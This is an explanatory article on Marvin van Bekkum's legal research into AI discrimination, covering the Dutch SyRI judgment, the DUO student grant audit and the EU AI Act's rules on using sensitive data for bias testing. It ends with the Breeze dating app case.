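# Marvin van Bekkum on sensitive data, discrimination and the EU AI Act

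## The SyRI judgment and the laws behind Van Bekkum's work

Marvin van Bekkum is a Dutch legal scholar who studies discrimination by AI systems and European law on personal data. Van Bekkum has bachelor's and master's degrees in both law and computing science from Radboud University in Nijmegen, and did doctoral research there at iHub, the university's interdisciplinary centre on digitalisation. Radboud's Institute for Computing and Information Sciences funded the doctorate, and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a professor of ICT and law, and the computer scientist Tom Heskes supervised it. The thesis, *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence* (Van Bekkum, 2026), examines how far insurers create risks of discrimination when they use AI to assess customers and set prices. The university set the defence for 11 May 2026. Four papers form the core of the thesis: an overview of AI in insurance,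 with Zuiderveen Borgesius and Heskes; a 2023 article with Zuiderveen Borgesius on data protection law and bias testing; a 2025 article, written alone, on a rule about such testing in the EU's AI Act; and a survey of the Dutch public with five co-authors. Before the thesis, Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) wrote *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, an article in the European Journal of Social Security analysing a court case that ended a government system for finding welfare fraud.

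Most of this work deals with the same problem. An organisation that wants to know whether its AI system disadvantages an ethnic minority usually needs to know who belongs to that minority, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on the use of personal data, in principle forbids it to collect that information. The court's decision in the welfare fraud case did not depend on this problem, but the case shows how it arises.

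### How SyRI worked

SyRI stands for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or risk indication system. Dutch public bodies used it to pick out people to investigate for benefit, allowance and tax fraud. It grew out of joint intervention teams that several of these bodies agreed to run in 2003. In an early project called Waterproof, officials compared water companies' consumption figures with the registered living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. The Dutch Data Protection Authority criticised the project. Parliament later gave the practice its own legal basis, which took effect in 2014. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that Parliament did so without debate, and that the government largely ignored objections from the Data Protection Authority and the Council of State, its adviser on legislation, that the plans hardly limited the data officials could collect.

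The rules allowed seventeen categories of data. Officials could link records of a person's work, taxes, fines, property, housing, debts, pension, benefits, student finance, permits and past compliance with the law, along with name, address, date of birth and gender. They could also see whether someone had health insurance, and whether the state had required them to take a civic integration programme, a duty that falls mainly on migrants from outside the EU. The Hague District Court (2020), which later judged the system, found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that fell outside the list.

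A SyRI project began when two or more bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to apply the system. They stated their aim, the data each would supply and the risk model they wanted. A steering group of the services involved advised the minister, who announced the start in the Government Gazette. The bodies then sent their files to the *Inlichtingenbureau*, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. Its staff merged the files, replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes, and kept the key in a separate file. Software compared the coded records with the risk model. If a person, company or address scored high enough, the foundation restored the identity and sent the ministry everything it had on that case except the key file.

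In the second phase, analysts at the ministry's inspectorate went through the potential hits, removed the ones they thought mistaken and decided which of the rest deserved a risk report, a notice that a particular person or company was worth investigating. The report went to the bodies that had asked for the project, and to the police or the public prosecutor if they requested it. It could stay in a register for two years. Nobody was legally required to tell the person concerned, who would learn of the report only by asking to see the register or when an investigation began. Officials could not impose a sanction based on a risk report alone.

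Little about the model is public. The state told the court that each risk indicator was worth points, that rarer indicators were worth more, and that a case scoring below a fixed cut-off produced no hit. The legislative papers give a few examples of indicators: two benefit recipients who register at different addresses but live at the same one, a bank balance that rises sharply within a year, and a person with several lock-up garages who registers a number of vehicles in a short time. According to the state, the model only compared existing facts using a "simple decision tree" and used no machine learning.

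The ministry launched five projects under the new law, including projects in neighbourhoods of Rotterdam and Haarlem. In Rotterdam, SyRI flagged 1,263 addresses as suspicious, according to The Correspondent's *An algorithm was taken to court and it lost*. The inspectorate had validated only one risk model, which was for whole neighbourhoods, and the state confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in what officials called problem districts.

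### The judgment of February 2020

In March 2018 a coalition of civil society groups, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists and the foundation Privacy First, sued the Dutch state. The trade union federation FNV joined the case later. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, sent the judges a letter about the dangers of the digital welfare state.

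Their main argument rested on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to respect for their private life. The Convention is a 1950 treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. Dutch judges may not test an act of parliament against the Dutch constitution but may test it against a treaty, so a challenge of this kind usually relies on the Convention.

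A state may interfere with private life only if the interference has a clear and accessible basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is "necessary in a democratic society". Under the last condition, judges ask whether the state has struck a fair balance between what a measure achieves and the burden it places on the people it affects. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life. The Hague District Court accepted that SyRI's aim was legitimate. It also rejected the claimants' argument that there was no pressing need for such a system, because the state had put social security fraud at 153 million euros and welfare fraud at between half a billion and one billion, and nobody had contested the figures. The judges left open whether the legal basis was clear enough and decided the case on whether the balance was fair.

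To strike this balance, the judges borrowed three principles from EU data protection law. Transparency requires that people can find out what happens to their data. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect data for a specific purpose and not use them for anything incompatible with it. Data minimisation requires the organisation to use no more data than that purpose needs. The judges also drew on *S. and Marper v United Kingdom*, a 2008 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights about police files of fingerprints and DNA. They took from it the idea that a state bears a special responsibility for striking the right balance when it adopts new technology.

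Secrecy did the most damage to the state's case. The government had kept the indicators, the model and the analysts' method from the public, parliament and the judges, because fraudsters might otherwise adapt their conduct. It said that the inspectorate had validated the model and that the decision tree was simple, but The Hague District Court could not check either claim. Someone with a risk report could hardly contest it without knowing what had raised the score, and someone whose data the system had processed without a hit could not find out whether the state had been right to use them. The judges did not require the state to publish the model. But they held that without insight into it, or further legal safeguards to compensate for the secrecy, they could not conclude that the interference was always proportionate.

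Those other safeguards were weak. Each participating body decided for itself whether its data were necessary, and no independent party reviewed the combined file in advance. The steering group's members came from services with an interest in catching fraud, and its advice did not bind the minister. A data protection impact assessment is an advance study of the risks of using data. The state had carried out one for the legislation as a whole, before the GDPR applied, but none for the separate projects.

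The judges found only a risk of discrimination. The claimants had argued that investigators who search only in poor districts find more irregularities there than elsewhere, which confirms the districts' bad reputation and leads to more searches. The court answered that using SyRI in problem districts need not in itself breach Article 8. But given the amount of data, some of it sensitive, and the use of risk profiles, the judges saw a danger that SyRI would unintentionally make connections based on prejudice, for instance against people of lower socio-economic status or with a migration background. They could not tell whether the state had done enough to prevent this, since they had not seen the model. The analysts' manual check for false hits did not reassure them, because its method was also secret.

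On 5 February 2020 the Hague District Court declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect, but it left much of the argument about the GDPR undecided. The claimants had invoked Article 22, which in principle prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The court held that a risk report had no legal effect but did affect the person significantly. It did not decide whether the report was an automated decision under the GDPR or whether an exception applied. Having found a breach of Article 8, the judges saw no need to test SyRI against any specific provision of the GDPR. They also refused to order the state to disclose its risk models or destroy the data it had gathered, and they left in force the separate section of the act that lets these bodies share data with one another.

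### How far the judgment reaches

The government announced in April 2020 that it would not appeal, which made the ruling final. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius approve of most of the reasoning. They are disturbed by how little the government explained, even to the court, and they call the link between non-discrimination and the right to private life innovative. They find it a little odd that the judges read the GDPR's principles into a human rights treaty when they could have applied the GDPR directly. They suggest that a human right may make a stronger impression than a technical regulation. The claimants had also put Article 8 at the centre of their case, and the judges may have wanted to avoid a dispute about the scope of the GDPR, which does not cover police investigations.

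Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius correct the court on two points. The judges wrote that the right to private life includes the protection of personal data. In EU law these are separate rights that partly overlap. A phone book contains personal data without necessarily intruding on anyone's private life, and a stalker who follows a victim down the street intrudes on the victim's private life even if he records nothing. The judges also saw no sign that the Convention protects personal data less than the GDPR's principles do. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the Convention does offer less protection, because the European Court of Human Rights does not apply Article 8 to every use of personal data. They expect neither mistake to cause problems in practice.

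Their larger reservation is about the effect of the ruling, which applies only to SyRI. Lawyers can learn little from the case about machine learning or automated decisions, because nobody outside the government knows what technology SyRI used. The state lost mainly because of its secrecy, so another fraud detection system might survive in court if the government were more open about it. The state also gave up little, as SyRI appears never to have been very successful at uncovering fraud.

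The ruling may have had more effect outside the courtroom. According to Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*, the Dutch employment agency began to review its own fraud systems in response, and many municipal councils started to question the legality of similar local systems. It also includes the tax service, which shut down a fraud detection system, but the Data Protection Authority had been investigating in that case, so the SyRI ruling is unlikely to have been the only cause.

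Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and Van Hoboken (2021) are more critical of the judgment in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*. They object that the court skipped the first condition of Article 8, a proper basis in law, which requires legislation to protect people against arbitrary use of power. They argue that the court thereby gave the government's secrecy a form of legitimacy, by treating it as a defect that sufficient safeguards can fix. They also criticise the court for treating discrimination as a matter of transparency under Article 8, although the Convention bans discrimination separately in Article 14. In their view, this approach may suggest that discrimination has a technical solution, and it draws attention away from the political and social side of a system aimed at the most vulnerable. They see transparency as only a precondition for addressing the real question, which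 is whether the state can justify the effects of such suspicion on people's lives.

The two readings are closer than their tone suggests. Both imply that a more transparent SyRI might have passed, and the judgment supports this, since the court said explicitly that risk profiles in fraud control do not in themselves breach Article 8. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius treat this as a limit on the ruling's usefulness in other cases, while Appelman and colleagues see it as a weakness in the ruling itself. The second view gained some support soon after the judgment, when the government proposed a broader law on data sharing between public bodies. Critics named it "Super SyRI", and the 2021 version worked in essentially the same way as SyRI, though it was aimed first at financial and organised crime.

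### What a test for discrimination would have needed

Full openness about the model would still not have settled whether SyRI discriminated, because discrimination can be indirect. Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, a trait such as ethnicity or gender on which non-discrimination law forbids unequal treatment. A SyRI indicator that added points for a certain ethnicity would have been a plain example. Indirect discrimination is harder to spot and need not be intended. It occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation cannot justify the practice by a legitimate aim and by means that are suitable and necessary.

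In data systems, indirect discrimination often works through a proxy, a seemingly neutral attribute that correlates with a protected characteristic. Postal codes are the usual example, as people of the same origin often live near each other. Among SyRI's seventeen categories, the duty to follow a civic integration programme would be an obvious proxy for a migration background. Data on housing or debts could be less obvious ones. The lower socio-economic status that worried the court is a harder case, because the EU's non-discrimination directives do not protect poverty as such. A system that singles out poor people conflicts with the directives only if it thereby puts a protected group at a disadvantage. A reader of the published indicators could guess which of them might act as proxies, but would need the results to see how strongly they did so, alone or together.

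So a tester has to count how many people the system flags in each group. In an invented example, a project covers 10,000 residents, of whom 4,000 have a migration background. The model flags 300 people, 200 with a migration background and 100 without. The rates are 5 per cent and roughly 1.7 per cent, so residents with a migration background are three times as likely to be flagged. This does not yet prove unlawful discrimination, because the state might be able to justify the difference. A judge would want to know, among other things, whether the flagged cases turned out to be fraud equally often in both groups. Van Bekkum describes the same two steps in an audit for insurers: measuring how the system treats different groups, then weighing all the circumstances of the case with the help of views from outside the company. For SyRI, the tester would also have needed figures for neighbourhoods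 where it never ran, because a comparison within one problem district does not test the choice of that district.

The AI Act now partly governs who should do such testing. The EU adopted the Act, its general law on AI systems, in 2024, four years after the judgment, and amended it in July 2026. The Act sorts systems by risk. It bans a small number of practices, including some forms of social scoring. It sets the heaviest duties short of a ban for high-risk systems, which are those for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about essential public benefits. Chatbots and certain other systems are subject to lighter transparency duties, and most other systems to few duties or none. It is debatable how the Act would have classified SyRI, which selected people for investigation but did not itself grant or withdraw benefits. If SyRI really was a simple decision tree that officials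 had drawn up by hand, it may not have been an AI system under the Act, whose definition requires a capability to infer.

The Act also divides responsibility between two parties. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a municipality buys a fraud model from a software company, the company is the provider and the municipality is the deployer. The company can easily be the one that understands the model while the municipality holds the files on the people the model affects. In SyRI's case, the ministry would probably have been both provider and deployer, because its inspectorate validated the model and worked with the results.

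Even with access to the risk model, either party would have needed to know who belonged to an ethnic minority to test whether SyRI discriminated against it. SyRI's files contained gender and date of birth, so an auditor could have compared women with men, or older residents with younger ones, but none of the seventeen categories of data covered ethnicity as such. Article 9 of the GDPR stood in the way of adding it. That article in principle prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data, or sensitive data for short. These include data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or trade union membership, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The GDPR has exceptions to the ban, but Van Bekkum concludes that none of them covers this kind of check. SyRI also illustrates the ban's purpose, since few people in a poor district of Rotterdam would have wanted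 the state to record their ethnicity next to their debts and tax files.

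## Whether the GDPR needs an exception for testing AI: the 2023 paper

Suppose an agency uses software to screen 10,000 students for grant fraud. The software flags 10 per cent of the students in group A, an ethnic minority (200 of 2,000), and 4 per cent of those in group B (320 of 8,000). The agency does not know which students belong to which group, so it sees only that 520 of the 10,000 were flagged, or 5.2 per cent. It would see the same total if the software flagged 5.2 per cent of each group (104 students in group A and 416 in group B).

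Even software that never uses ethnicity may rely on proxies for it, and Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, describes a test for them. The paper's example is software that scores students on three factors: their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' home. The tester first measures how strongly each factor correlates with ethnicity, then tries to predict ethnicity from all three together, because factors that correlate only weakly with ethnicity on their own can predict it well in combination. If the prediction is accurate, the combination is a proxy. Accuracy has to be judged against a baseline, because with the invented numbers above, someone who guesses "group B" every time is right for 80 per cent of the students. To check the prediction, the tester has to know the real ethnicity of a representative set of students.

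Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius published *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* in Computer Law and Security Review in 2023. They ask whether the GDPR stops organisations from using sensitive data for this purpose, and whether legislators should create a new exception to allow it.

### The student grant checks at DUO

Van Bekkum took the three factors from a real system. DUO, the Dutch education agency, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents, and some students claim it by registering at an address where they do not live. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a simple risk profile to help decide whom to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that each student received a score between 0 and 180, with higher scores for vocational students, younger students and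 students who lived near their parents. A score of 60 or more meant high risk. DUO employees then went through the list and manually chose whom to investigate, sometimes with a home visit. According to the legal information service DataGuidance, the Dutch Data Protection Authority later found that the factors were based on "experience and common sense" and had no objective justification. DUO selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022.

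In 2023 journalists reported that 367 of the 376 students whom lawyers were assisting in disputes with DUO had a migration background. DUO then commissioned an investigation from Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias. For its first report, in March 2024, the foundation had no data on students' origins, so it could only measure whether DUO selected students for home visits more often than their risk scores would predict if they were of a certain age, education type or distance. Van Bekkum writes that such a test can give only a first impression of bias.

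The follow-up, Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), used data from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, so DUO did not have to collect ethnicity data. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* explains that DUO does not record students' origin during the checks because of the GDPR. DUO sent the statistics office files with students' citizen service numbers, the three factors, their risk category and the outcome of any check or appeal. In May 2024 the office returned group totals on the origin of more than 300,000 grant recipients from five different years. It rounded the totals to the nearest ten and published nothing on groups smaller than ten. The measure was rough because it depended on where students and their parents were born, so a student whose grandparents had migrated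 counted as Dutch.

For 2014, the year that best covers all types of students, the risk profile labelled students with a non-European migration background as high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. DUO's employees selected them for a home visit 6.2 times as often, and these students were 3.0 times as likely to get a home visit that found no misuse. Algorithm Audit traced the profile's contribution to these disparities to the extra points for vocational education and for living close to one's parents, both of which correlated strongly with a non-European background.

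The manual selection made the gap much wider. Even among students with a high-risk label, employees picked those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. A test of the risk profile alone would have missed this. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice among individual officials. It mentions the work instructions as a possible cause, such as a rule exempting student houses from home visits, but it did not investigate the cause. It also could not establish whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often, because DUO had checked them far more than others and the random sample that might have corrected for this was too small.

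The Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination in 2024 and announced 61 million euros in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

### Why the GDPR stands in the way

The EU's non-discrimination directives protect six characteristics. Four of them are also sensitive data under the GDPR: disability, religion or belief, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Age and gender normally are not. Some sensitive data, such as trade union membership and genetic data, have no counterpart in the directives. The GDPR's ban on using sensitive data also covers data that "reveal" ethnicity, so Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that an organisation may not infer ethnicity from other data either.

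Five of the exceptions in Article 9(2) might conceivably allow a test for discrimination. The most obvious is explicit consent, which must be specific, informed and freely given. People cannot consent freely if they have reason to fear the consequences of refusing. In the paper's main example, an employer wants to know the ethnicity of job applicants in order to test its recruitment software. Applicants may think they won't get the job if they refuse, so their consent is generally invalid. Students who depend on DUO for their grant would be in a similar position. The employer could wait until it has filled the post and then ask the rejected applicants, who have less to lose. But it may find the question awkward, and if many people refuse, the sample is no longer representative. Consent remains possible where the organisation has no such power over people.

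The exception for employment and social security law applies only where EU law, national law or a collective agreement under national law authorises the use of the data. Dutch law, for example, lets employers use health data to help a sick employee return to work, but it has no similar rule for testing AI. The exception for legal claims covers only concrete disputes, so an organisation cannot rely on it to prevent lawsuits that nobody has threatened. The last two exceptions, for substantial public interest and for research and statistics, also require a basis in EU or national law. In 2023 Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius knew of no such law in the EU. The United Kingdom had passed one, but it had since left the EU. The AI Act now contains an exception of this kind.

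Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that the GDPR does hinder organisations that want to test their AI systems for discrimination. Some specialists in non-discrimination law had suggested the opposite, and one saw a need to "myth bust" the idea that data protection law is an obstacle. The two researchers reply that they could find no detailed argument for this view. The GDPR's drafting history also supports their reading. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency proposed clarifying that organisations may collect sensitive data to combat discrimination, but the legislators did not adopt the proposal. The two sides may disagree partly because they have different kinds of data collection in mind. A state that compiles equality statistics under a statute is in a much better legal position than a company that wants to test its own software.

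Even with an exception to Article 9, an organisation would need one of the legal grounds that the GDPR requires for any use of personal data, and would have to comply with the rest of the regulation.

### The arguments for and against an exception

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius find rather strong the argument that an exception would make discrimination easier to detect. An organisation could test its own system, then repair it or stop using it. Regulators could check employers more easily if employers recorded the ethnicity of their staff and applicants. Researchers could also help if organisations shared the data with them.

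They support the claim that testers need sensitive data with a 2016 article by Žliobaitė and Custers, who argue that such data may be necessary to avoid discrimination in data-driven models. *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness* (2020) goes further and proposes that developers actively use sensitive attributes to observe and control discrimination. It rejects the common alternative of deleting those attributes, since their proxies remain. *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) warns that deleting the proxies as well can leave a model virtually useless, and that it may be impossible to find all the correlations in a large data set beforehand. These are good reasons why somebody must have the data, but they do not show that the organisation under test should hold them.

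Several objections apply to storing sensitive data at all. Many people dislike an organisation keeping a record of their ethnicity or religion, even if nobody looks at it, and both the Court of Justice of the EU and the European Court of Human Rights accept that storage alone can interfere with fundamental rights. The data can also leak. Organisations may find new uses for them, such as personalised marketing based on sexual orientation, and the police may demand access. The paper's gravest example is from the German occupation of the Netherlands, when the Nazis could easily find Jewish people because the population register included everyone's religion and ethnicity.

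Organisations could also use an exception as a pretext for collecting sensitive data. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite Balayn and Gürses, who warned in a 2021 report for the digital rights network EDRi that de-biasing may lead to more data collection about the groups most vulnerable to surveillance. A narrow exception with strict safeguards would reduce that danger if it were enforced.

Each side has a symbolic argument. People may trust an organisation more if they know it tests for discrimination, or if they know it does not collect their sensitive data. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius mention both arguments for completeness and find neither strong.

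The last objection is that access to the data does not guarantee a fair system. In interviews that Andrus, Spitzer, Brown and Xiang published in 2021, practitioners said they knew few practical examples of de-biasing techniques, and their data were often inaccurate because another party had gathered them for another purpose. An interview study from 2019 found that many companies had no infrastructure for collecting such data accurately and did not always know which groups to compare. Balayn and Gürses add that the techniques treat fairness as a statistical matter and ignore what the people affected may need. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore question whether a new exception was justified in 2023, but expect the case for one to grow stronger as the techniques improve.

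The DUO audit weakens this objection somewhat, because detecting the problem took little more than comparing rates between groups. Correcting such a problem can be harder, but an organisation that cannot make a system fair can still stop using it. A Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism has advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services altogether, citing DUO as one example, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

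Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius do not say whether legislators should adopt an exception. In a summary for privacy professionals, *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination*, they recall changing their minds repeatedly during the year of writing. They would agree that an exception was a good idea, and after a night's sleep one of them would call the other to say that the risks were too high. They do hold firmly that the GDPR hinders testing AI for discrimination and that any exception must come with strict safeguards. In the Dutch version of the article, *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), they also reject the idea that privacy and non-discrimination are simply opposed here, since the ban on using sensitive data is itself meant to prevent discrimination. They write that the choice between these interests needs democratic legitimacy,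 so academics should not make it.

### Safeguards and other ways to test

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest limiting any exception to cases where sensitive data are necessary, and perhaps to systems with a serious risk of discrimination. They also suggest that the law require technical limits on re-use and strong security measures, such as replacing names with codes. They consider it a weakness if the law lets the developer decide which safeguards are appropriate. Another option is a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which data protection authorities supervise how the data are stored and used.

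Synthetic data could shorten how long anyone keeps the real records. A computer generates fictitious people whose characteristics have roughly the same distribution as those of the real ones, and the tester works with this data instead. Somebody still has to collect the real data first. Experts disagree on how well synthetic data work for testing AI systems, and the privacy gain seems to vary greatly. In the Dutch version, Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that several researchers found hardly any improvement over older anonymisation methods.

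A tester might also infer ethnicity, for example from surnames. Findings about the origin of DUO students were based on surnames and estimates until the statistics office supplied its figures, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). Inference raises a legal problem, and errors in the inferred labels can also distort the result. Van Bekkum notes that automatic labelling methods probably still need real sensitive data to check the labels.

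The most promising alternative is a trusted third party that holds the data and does the testing. The 2023 paper names national statistics offices as candidates because they have long collected sensitive data on a large scale. Using secure multi-party computation, such an office could test a company's model without seeing the model or showing the company the sensitive data. The technique is complex to set up, and Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted whether a third party would be practical and affordable.

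A year later the DUO follow-up showed that a simpler version can work, at least for a public agency with files on hundreds of thousands of people. But the figures arrived ten months after the minister announced the investigations, and they described a system DUO had already used for over a decade. A developer who wants to test successive versions before release would need something faster, and it is unclear whether a private company could get the same service. Using a third party also does not remove the oldest danger. The wartime register was itself an official population record, so moving the data to a state office protects people from companies more than from a hostile government.

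Holstege and colleagues tried to do without group labels. They gave their software DUO's records on 214,599 students from 2014, with the three factors and the risk label but nothing about origin. The software began with all students in one group and split them repeatedly, each time dividing the group in which the risk label varied most. They kept a fifth of the records apart to check whether the differences were due to chance. The software produced three groups. In one, with 35,042 students, half had a high-risk label, compared with 19 and 3 per cent in the others. The students in this group were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents.

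Since DUO's profile scored students on exactly these factors, the software's results largely reproduced the profile's rules. The researchers needed the totals from Statistics Netherlands to estimate that 41 per cent of this group had a non-European migration background, against 17 and 10 per cent in the other two. They present the method as a starting point for human experts, who would still have to find out which people the software had grouped together.

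## The AI Act's rule on sensitive data for bias testing: from Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The GDPR lets organisations use sensitive data for reasons of substantial public interest, but only if an EU or national law provides for it. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, contained such a provision for bias testing in Article 10(5). Van Bekkum analysed it in February 2025, in what was probably the first in-depth paper on the subject. Article 10(5) never applied, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced it with a broader rule, Article 4a, six days before it was due to start applying on 2 August 2026. Article 4a copies the old conditions almost word for word, so much of the 2025 analysis still holds, but far more organisations can now use the exception.

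### Who could use Article 10(5), and for what

Article 10(5) allowed only providers of high-risk AI systems to use sensitive data, and only where this was "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias.

The software had to be an AI system. Van Bekkum considers the decisive part of the Act's definition to be the capability to infer, which roughly means that the software derives outputs or models from the input it receives. Excel's auto-sum function does not qualify. Traditional software that follows hand-written rules also seems to fall outside the definition, although the context can change that, and the provider has to assess whether the definition applies. The system also had to be high-risk, either because certain EU product laws cover it or because its use appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The Act exempts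 some listed systems, but never one that profiles people.

Only the provider could rely on the exception, and only to carry out a duty in Article 10(2). Under points (f) and (g), providers of high-risk systems must examine their datasets for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take appropriate measures against them. The duty covers the data used to train the system, tune it (validation data) and check the result (testing data). Van Bekkum concludes that a provider could not use sensitive data to look for biases in the model itself, or for biases that arise when someone uses the system in a setting it was not designed for.

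The words "strictly necessary" come from the case law of the Court of Justice of the EU on personal data. In *Schecke* (2010), the court rejected rules on publishing the names of farm subsidy recipients because the legislator could have chosen a less intrusive measure that still served the aim. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive on storing telecommunications data because the directive lacked precise rules to limit the interference to what was strictly necessary.

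For bias testing, this means a provider must decide beforehand which biases to look for and how finding them would help prevent discrimination. If a method without sensitive data works, the provider must use it. Otherwise a sample may be enough, and a statistical power analysis can show how small it can be. The provider should also delete the data quickly, since the risk of a breach grows the longer they are kept. Van Bekkum thinks this standard is demanding. Developers can measure bias, but preventing discrimination is "not an exact science", so it is hard to define in advance exactly which data the goal requires.

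### The conditions and the GDPR

Article 10(5) added six conditions. Under (a), the provider must be unable to detect and correct bias effectively with other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data. Under (b), it must put technical limits on re-use and apply state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation. Condition (c) requires strict, documented access controls and duties of confidentiality, and (d) forbids giving other parties access to the data. Under (e), the provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Under (f), it must record why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not suffice.

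Conditions (b) to (f) overlap with the GDPR's principles. Condition (a) treats synthetic and anonymised data as equivalent, which Van Bekkum considers a drafting mistake because the GDPR may still apply to synthetic records that someone can link to a real person. Van Bekkum reads condition (d) as ruling out data-sharing platforms, though a provider could apparently still receive anonymised data from a national statistics office.

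The GDPR continues to apply alongside these conditions. It requires personal data to be accurate, which is hard to apply to ethnicity because the term has different meanings in different countries. The Court of Justice has held that no single criterion determines ethnicity. A provider could ask people how they identify or use fixed criteria, but Van Bekkum knows of no established best practice.

The provider also needs one of the lawful bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent is often invalid here too. A task in the public interest is mainly a basis for public bodies. A company could claim a legitimate interest in preventing discrimination, but it would have to inform people and let them object, and if many objected, the remaining data might no longer be representative. Van Bekkum therefore considers a legal obligation, under Article 6(1)(c), the most plausible basis for both companies and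 public bodies. Banks already rely on this basis when the law requires them to look for fraud. For bias testing, the obligation would be the duty to examine datasets in Article 10(2) of the AI Act.

### Three limits and a mild verdict

Van Bekkum finds that the exception left out the deployer, who often knows most about how a system works in practice. Suppose a provider in Greece rents a recruitment system to an employer in the Netherlands. The provider may know little about Dutch applicants, while the employer could not use Article 10(5) to test the system on them. The Act does not require the two to work together on this. The problem does not arise if one organisation both builds and uses the system. A deployer also becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it makes a "substantial modification" to it. Article 3(23) defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in use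 that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, although Van Bekkum writes that the Act leaves the term open. It may still be hard to tell whether a small insurer becomes a provider by fine-tuning a bought model on its own customers' data.

The exception also left out biases that come from the algorithm or from the way people use it. Van Bekkum thinks the legislator did this on purpose, to stop providers from processing sensitive data throughout a system's life. That protects privacy, but a provider could have an unbiased dataset and still have no way to check whether the finished system treats people equally.

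The Act does not define bias. The word could refer to a calculation error, such as the software fault that required a correction to the distribution of seats after Saxony's 2024 state election. It could refer to skewed data, such as the ten years of CVs, most of them from men, that trained a recruitment tool Amazon later scrapped. Or it could refer to a skewed group of users. Van Bekkum thinks skewed data fit the purpose of Article 10(5) best, but the wording does not settle the matter. A general duty can adapt to different systems, but it leaves smaller providers, who may lack the expertise, to work out what to look for.

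Van Bekkum concludes that the exception is not a "silver bullet", especially for companies that rent out AI as a service, but remains useful during development. He says it "should be applauded" as one of the first attempts by any legislator to balance data protection and non-discrimination in this field. This judgment is warmer than the 2023 paper's view of the idea of an exception, though it concerns a narrow exception with most of the safeguards called for in that paper.

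### The dating app that could not test itself

Van Bekkum illustrates the limits with Breeze, a Dutch dating app with roughly 30,000 active users a month. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) analyses the case in detail. Breeze shows each user only a few profiles a day, so its algorithm largely determines whom people can meet. Some users complained that they saw little ethnic diversity. The company suspected that its algorithm showed dark-skinned users less often and took the question to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose decisions on discrimination are advisory.

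The app used collaborative filtering, which recommends profiles liked by people whose past likes resemble the user's own. This requires no data on ethnicity, but it picks up any ethnic pattern in the likes. Suppose that 90 per cent of users are light-skinned, and that everyone likes 30 per cent of the profiles from their own group and 20 per cent of those from the other group. If the app showed profiles at random, light-skinned users would receive 29 likes per 100 views and dark-skinned users 21. An app that favours profiles with the best chance of a match would then put light-skinned users first. If it shows only a few profiles a day, this moderate gap in likes can become a much larger gap in visibility. Users who are rarely shown also have fewer chances to collect likes.

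On 6 September 2023 the Institute decided that this was indirect rather than direct discrimination, because the algorithm had no access to users' ethnicity or photos. Users may have ethnic preferences when they choose a date, but in the Institute's view Breeze may not amplify them. The company had asked whether it was allowed to adjust the algorithm, and the Institute answered that it was obliged to. Adjusting it would not count as positive discrimination, since this would only put dark-skinned users in a more equal position.

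The decision is weaker as evidence of discrimination than as a statement of principle. The Institute accepted Breeze's suspicion without statistical proof and did not examine whether the company could justify the difference. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think a justification is conceivable, so Breeze may not have broken the law. To measure the difference, Breeze would have needed data on its users' ethnicity, which it did not record, and the users who agreed to supply that data might not have been representative.

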